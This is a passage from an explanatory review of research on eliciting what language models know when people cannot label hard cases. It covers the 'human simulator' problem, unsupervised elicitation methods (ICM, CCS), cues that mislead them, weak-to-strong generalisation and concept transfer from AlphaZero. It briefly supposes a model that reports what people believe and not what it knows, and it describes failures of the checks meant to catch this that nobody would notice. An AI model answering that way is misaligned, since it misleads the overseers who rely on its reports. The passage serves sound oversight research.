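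Like the proof in *ZIN* about pooled data, the first theorem shows that the wrong outcome is possible, not that it is likely. Real training favours some of the models that fit the data over others. Christiano and colleagues themselves find it plausible at first sight that the most natural way for the network to answer would be to translate what it already understands. The theorem also covers only methods that judge a model by its behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine a model's internal activations.

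The proof makes the problem easier than it really is in one respect, by assuming that people and the model divide the world into the same variables. Friedl and colleagues leave open what an honest answer would be if a question referred to something with no counterpart in the model.

### Finding labels that fit together

Researchers have tried two substitutes for human labels on hard cases. In *easy-to-hard generalisation*, they train the model on easy cases that people can label and hope that it applies the same rule to hard ones. This strategy fails against the human simulator in the vault. In *unsupervised elicitation*, they use no human labels and look for labels that are consistent with one another according to the model. The labels then contain no human mistakes for the model to copy, although a language model has already learnt a great deal about human beliefs from its training text.

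Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, propose a method of the second kind, internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α · Σ log P(label of example i | example i and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

P is the probability that a pretrained language model gives to a label after reading the other examples with their labels, and α sets the weight of this term. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9, the natural logs of those probabilities sum to −0.42. If it gives each 0.6, they sum to −2.04. The first set of labels is better because it seems to follow a rule the model can recognise.

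Labelling everything "true" would also be easy to predict, so the score subtracts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both labelled "true". Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time. It repairs any contradiction that results and keeps every change that raises the score. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less and less often as the search goes on.

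On standard tests, models fine-tuned on ICM's labels were almost as accurate as models fine-tuned on correct labels. They scored 77.0% against 78.1% on school maths problems, and 90.9% against 92.0% on questions about common misconceptions. Wen and colleagues were suspicious of these results, so they repeated the work with a file that had the correct labels removed, and one of them replicated it with separate code.

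One test used a task at which models are much better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the task is to say which the man wrote. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time on the test examples. ICM reached about 80%, the same as training on the correct labels. Using human labels as examples did not bring out the model's full ability. So a method can bring out an ability its supervisors lack, at least when the model already has the concept.

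The test is less informative about confounds because any cue that helps predict the author's gender is legitimate, so there is no unwanted feature that ICM could wrongly rely on.

Wen and colleagues also tested ICM on a concept the model was unlikely to apply without being told. They built pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as the better one. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. Anyone who knew the rule could label the poems in seconds, but nothing in the unlabelled poems indicates that mentioning the sun makes a poem better. Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM can elicit only concepts that are "salient" to the model, and that people still need to check whether the model has interpreted an instruction as intended.

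ICM's mistakes may also be hard to average out. Wen and colleagues flipped some correct labels at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's, and the randomly flipped set gave worse results. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding better. If so, ICM's errors also follow a pattern. That helps when the model's understanding is close to what the designers want, but if the model misunderstands the task, the same error would recur throughout the data.

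### Adding a cue that stands out

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested both substitutes on data that contained a competing feature. They used maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and picked one of the two at random to carry this feature. In one version the prompt said that a character agreed with that solution, in another the solution had extra punctuation, and in the third it was in the past or future tense.

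| Added cue | Loss of accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A character agrees with the solution | More than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | Less than 5 points |
| A different tense | Less than 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement did the most damage because it is the most salient of the three to a language model.

The cue's placement was random, so it did not predict the correct answer. It is therefore not a spurious variable in the usual sense, which requires the variable to predict the label in training. With enough correct labels, an ordinarily trained model would learn to ignore such a cue. A method without labels has no evidence that the cue is useless, so a feature can mislead it just by being prominent.

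Contrast-consistent search (CCS), one of the methods they tested, shows how this happens. It takes the model's activations for each statement followed by "Yes" and then by "No", and looks for a direction in which the two get confident and opposite scores. Truth and agreement with the character satisfy this condition equally well, because only one of the two answers is right and the character agrees with only one of them.

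Easy-to-hard generalisation was not reliable protection either. To test this method, Canavan and colleagues trained a *linear probe* (a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input) on true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then applied the probe to the harder tasks.

A second experiment used a feature that occurs naturally in the data. The statements came from a fact-checking website and had separate, uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. With a prompt for political leaning, every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than factual correctness. With a prompt for factual correctness, the same was true of every method except ensembles of probes built from the main directions of variation in the activations.

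The same thing happened with online comments. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, all but one of the methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least about as well as explicitness. The exception was repeated prompting, where the model labels some examples and then uses them as a guide for the next round. It was a stand-in for ICM that needed less compute, and earlier work had found its labels about as accurate as ICM's.

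Real tasks beyond human ability may be difficult in other ways. Many standard test sets have equal numbers of true and false statements, but people can't check that balance when they can't judge the answers. When all the maths solutions in training were correct, two of the probe methods did significantly worse than on balanced data. When all were incorrect, they did as well or better, which Canavan and colleagues had not expected.

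Some questions also have no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, hoping for extreme scores on the maths and middling ones on the politics. They measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from the maths. A method equally confident about both would get roughly 50%. No method that worked without correct labels for the task reached 60%, although some ranked the maths solutions well. A user could not have told from the scores which questions had a definite answer.

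### Combining methods, and failures that nobody would notice

Canavan and colleagues tried to improve on these results in two ways. They combined the two substitutes by training a probe to be consistent on the hard task and correct on the easy one. The easy examples might rule out features unrelated to truth, such as agreement. They also built ensembles of 128 or 256 probes, hoping that some would track truth even if the most prominent one did not. Both methods sometimes did better than the others, and some ensembles did so on the political statements, but neither method worked reliably across the tests.

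An ensemble also needs a way to decide which probes to trust. One version gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy task, so it still depended on easy cases being a good guide to hard ones. Another reversed the output of any probe that disagreed with the majority, which helps only if the majority tracks the right feature.

Even these results are somewhat inflated. A probe found without labels separates statements into two sets but does not show which set is true. Canavan and colleagues chose whichever reading scored better against the correct answers. This is only one yes-or-no choice, but on a task nobody can judge, nobody would have the correct answers needed to make it. They also chose which layer of the model to read by how well CCS did on the unmodified maths problems.

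They warn that such failures would be silent. Suppose a company uses unsupervised elicitation to label thousands of plans as legal or illegal when its lawyers can't tell. The method might instead label plans by whether they sound like something a lawyer would approve. The labels would be consistent, the confidence scores would be high, and the lawyers would agree with nearly every label on plans they could judge. None of these checks would reveal the mistake, and the company might learn of it only after carrying out an illegal plan.

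A good result on an ordinary benchmark would not rule this out, because the benchmark may contain no feature that stands out more than truth. Canavan and colleagues add that their own tests have the same weakness, since a real task could present a difficulty they did not think of. They also did not test fine-tuning, or methods in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one.

### A strong model trained by a weak one

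In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, researchers use a weak model to stand in for human supervisors and a strong one for a model more capable than people. The weak model, the teacher, learns from correct labels and then labels new data. The strong model, the student, trains on those labels and often becomes more accurate than its teacher.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, ask whether this still works when the data contain a confound. They call the examples that break the usual correlation, such as waterbirds on land, the minority group. The answer depends on the minority's share of the labelled data that trained the teacher, η_ℓ, and its share of the unlabelled data that the teacher labels for the student, η_u.

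They derive the errors of both models for a simplified case, a form of linear regression. Suppose that the two models represent the groups in entirely different ways and that unlabelled data are plentiful. Up to a common factor, the errors on a test set with equal groups are then

teacher: p + (½ − η_ℓ)² · M
student: 1 + (η_u − η_ℓ)² · M

Here p is at least 2 and measures how complicated the teacher's representation of the groups is. M measures how far apart the groups are in that representation. Take p = 2, M = 20 and a teacher trained on data with a 40% minority:

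| Minority share in the student's data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, the same as the teacher's | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 2.8 |

The student has less than half its teacher's error when the shares match, but does worse than its teacher when they differ greatly, and in that case more unlabelled data would not help. In the general theory, the student always improves on the teacher if the two shares are equal and there are enough unlabelled examples. If the shares differ, it may not improve, and its advantage tends to shrink as the gap grows.

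Experiments on four image collections, including Waterbirds, were broadly consistent with this. As the student's data became more balanced, the student gained more if the teacher had learnt from balanced data, but less if the teacher had learnt from the original, unbalanced data. A teacher that relies on the background mislabels many of the minority images. Adding more of these images to balance the student's data usually helps against a confound, but here it also adds wrong labels.

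Designers can make the shares roughly equal without naming the confound by drawing both sets of data at random from the same source. They can't do this for a task beyond human ability, because the labelled examples have to be easy enough for people to judge, while the unlabelled ones are hard. Cases where something looks right but isn't will be rare among the easy examples and may be common among the hard ones.

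Liu, Dong and Lei also propose a remedy for mismatched shares that needs no group labels. After the student has trained on the teacher's labels, they keep only the examples on which it is most confident and train it again with a more forgiving loss:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

In this formula, p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. When p is 0.01, the ordinary loss is 4.6, but the new loss with q = 0.7 is about 1.4. A wrong label from the teacher therefore has less influence on the student.

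The remedy improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons between pairs of models. The average relative gain was between 4% and 12%, depending on the image collection. Accuracy on the worst group rose by a relative 21% on Waterbirds, and by 4% and 8% on two other collections.

When the teacher is biased and the student's data are balanced, part of this gain comes from discarding minority images, because the student is less often confident about them. This brings the two shares closer together, which should help according to the theory. But it also removes many of the examples from which the student could have learned that the background is unreliable, which would be a waste if better labels for them were available. Someone also has to choose q and the number of examples to keep, and on a task nobody can judge, there would be no correct labels to guide that choice.

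### Teaching a machine's concepts to experts

Another approach is to extend what people can judge. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with AlphaZero, a chess program that learnt by playing against itself. They searched its internal representations for concepts, without knowing in advance what they were looking for, and kept those that were new to human chess and teachable. They then taught the concepts to four grandmasters by showing them example positions with AlphaZero's moves, and the grandmasters got better at solving similar positions.

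If this worked widely, people could learn to label features they can't currently perceive. They would not need a description in words, since the grandmasters learnt from examples. Experts could then sort data into groups by such a feature, or recognise it when they inspect a model's internal features, as the judges in SHIFT did with gender. "Inarticulable" would then describe people's abilities before training rather than a permanent limit.

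The study gives only limited support for this hope. It involved four people, all among the best players in the world. Schut and colleagues also selected concepts for being teachable, so the players' success doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, give some reason to expect difficulty. In a different chess model that plays at grandmaster level, they identified human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers.

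Chess researchers also don't have to decide whether a feature is unwanted, because any concept that helps a player win is a good one. In the imaginary example of a drug that alters lung tissue, a radiologist who learnt to see the change would also predict pneumonia better on that hospital's data, but would still have to discover that the change came from the drug before rejecting it as a feature.

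### Tests with an answer key

These experiments all use tasks whose answers people know. The bloggers had stated their gender, the maths problems had solutions, fact-checkers had rated the political statements, and people can judge chess moves by how well they work. Without such answers, nobody could have scored the methods. People can also describe the competing features, as they can with planted confounds.

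An imitation may also be easier than the real task in a way that is hard to correct. ICM works when the wanted concept is salient to the model. Language models have read many correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems, often with comments on which is which, so correctness is probably salient for those problems. On a question that no human has answered correctly, what people generally believe might be more salient than the truth.

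A stricter test could use questions that nobody can answer yet but that people will be able to answer later. Friedl and colleagues mention Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846, about one degree from the predicted place. Researchers could record a model's answers to such questions and wait. Because the designers wouldn't know the correct answers, they couldn't build them into the test, even by accident. But this method only covers questions that people can eventually check, and Friedl and colleagues doubt that people will ever be able to observe every fact they want to ask about.
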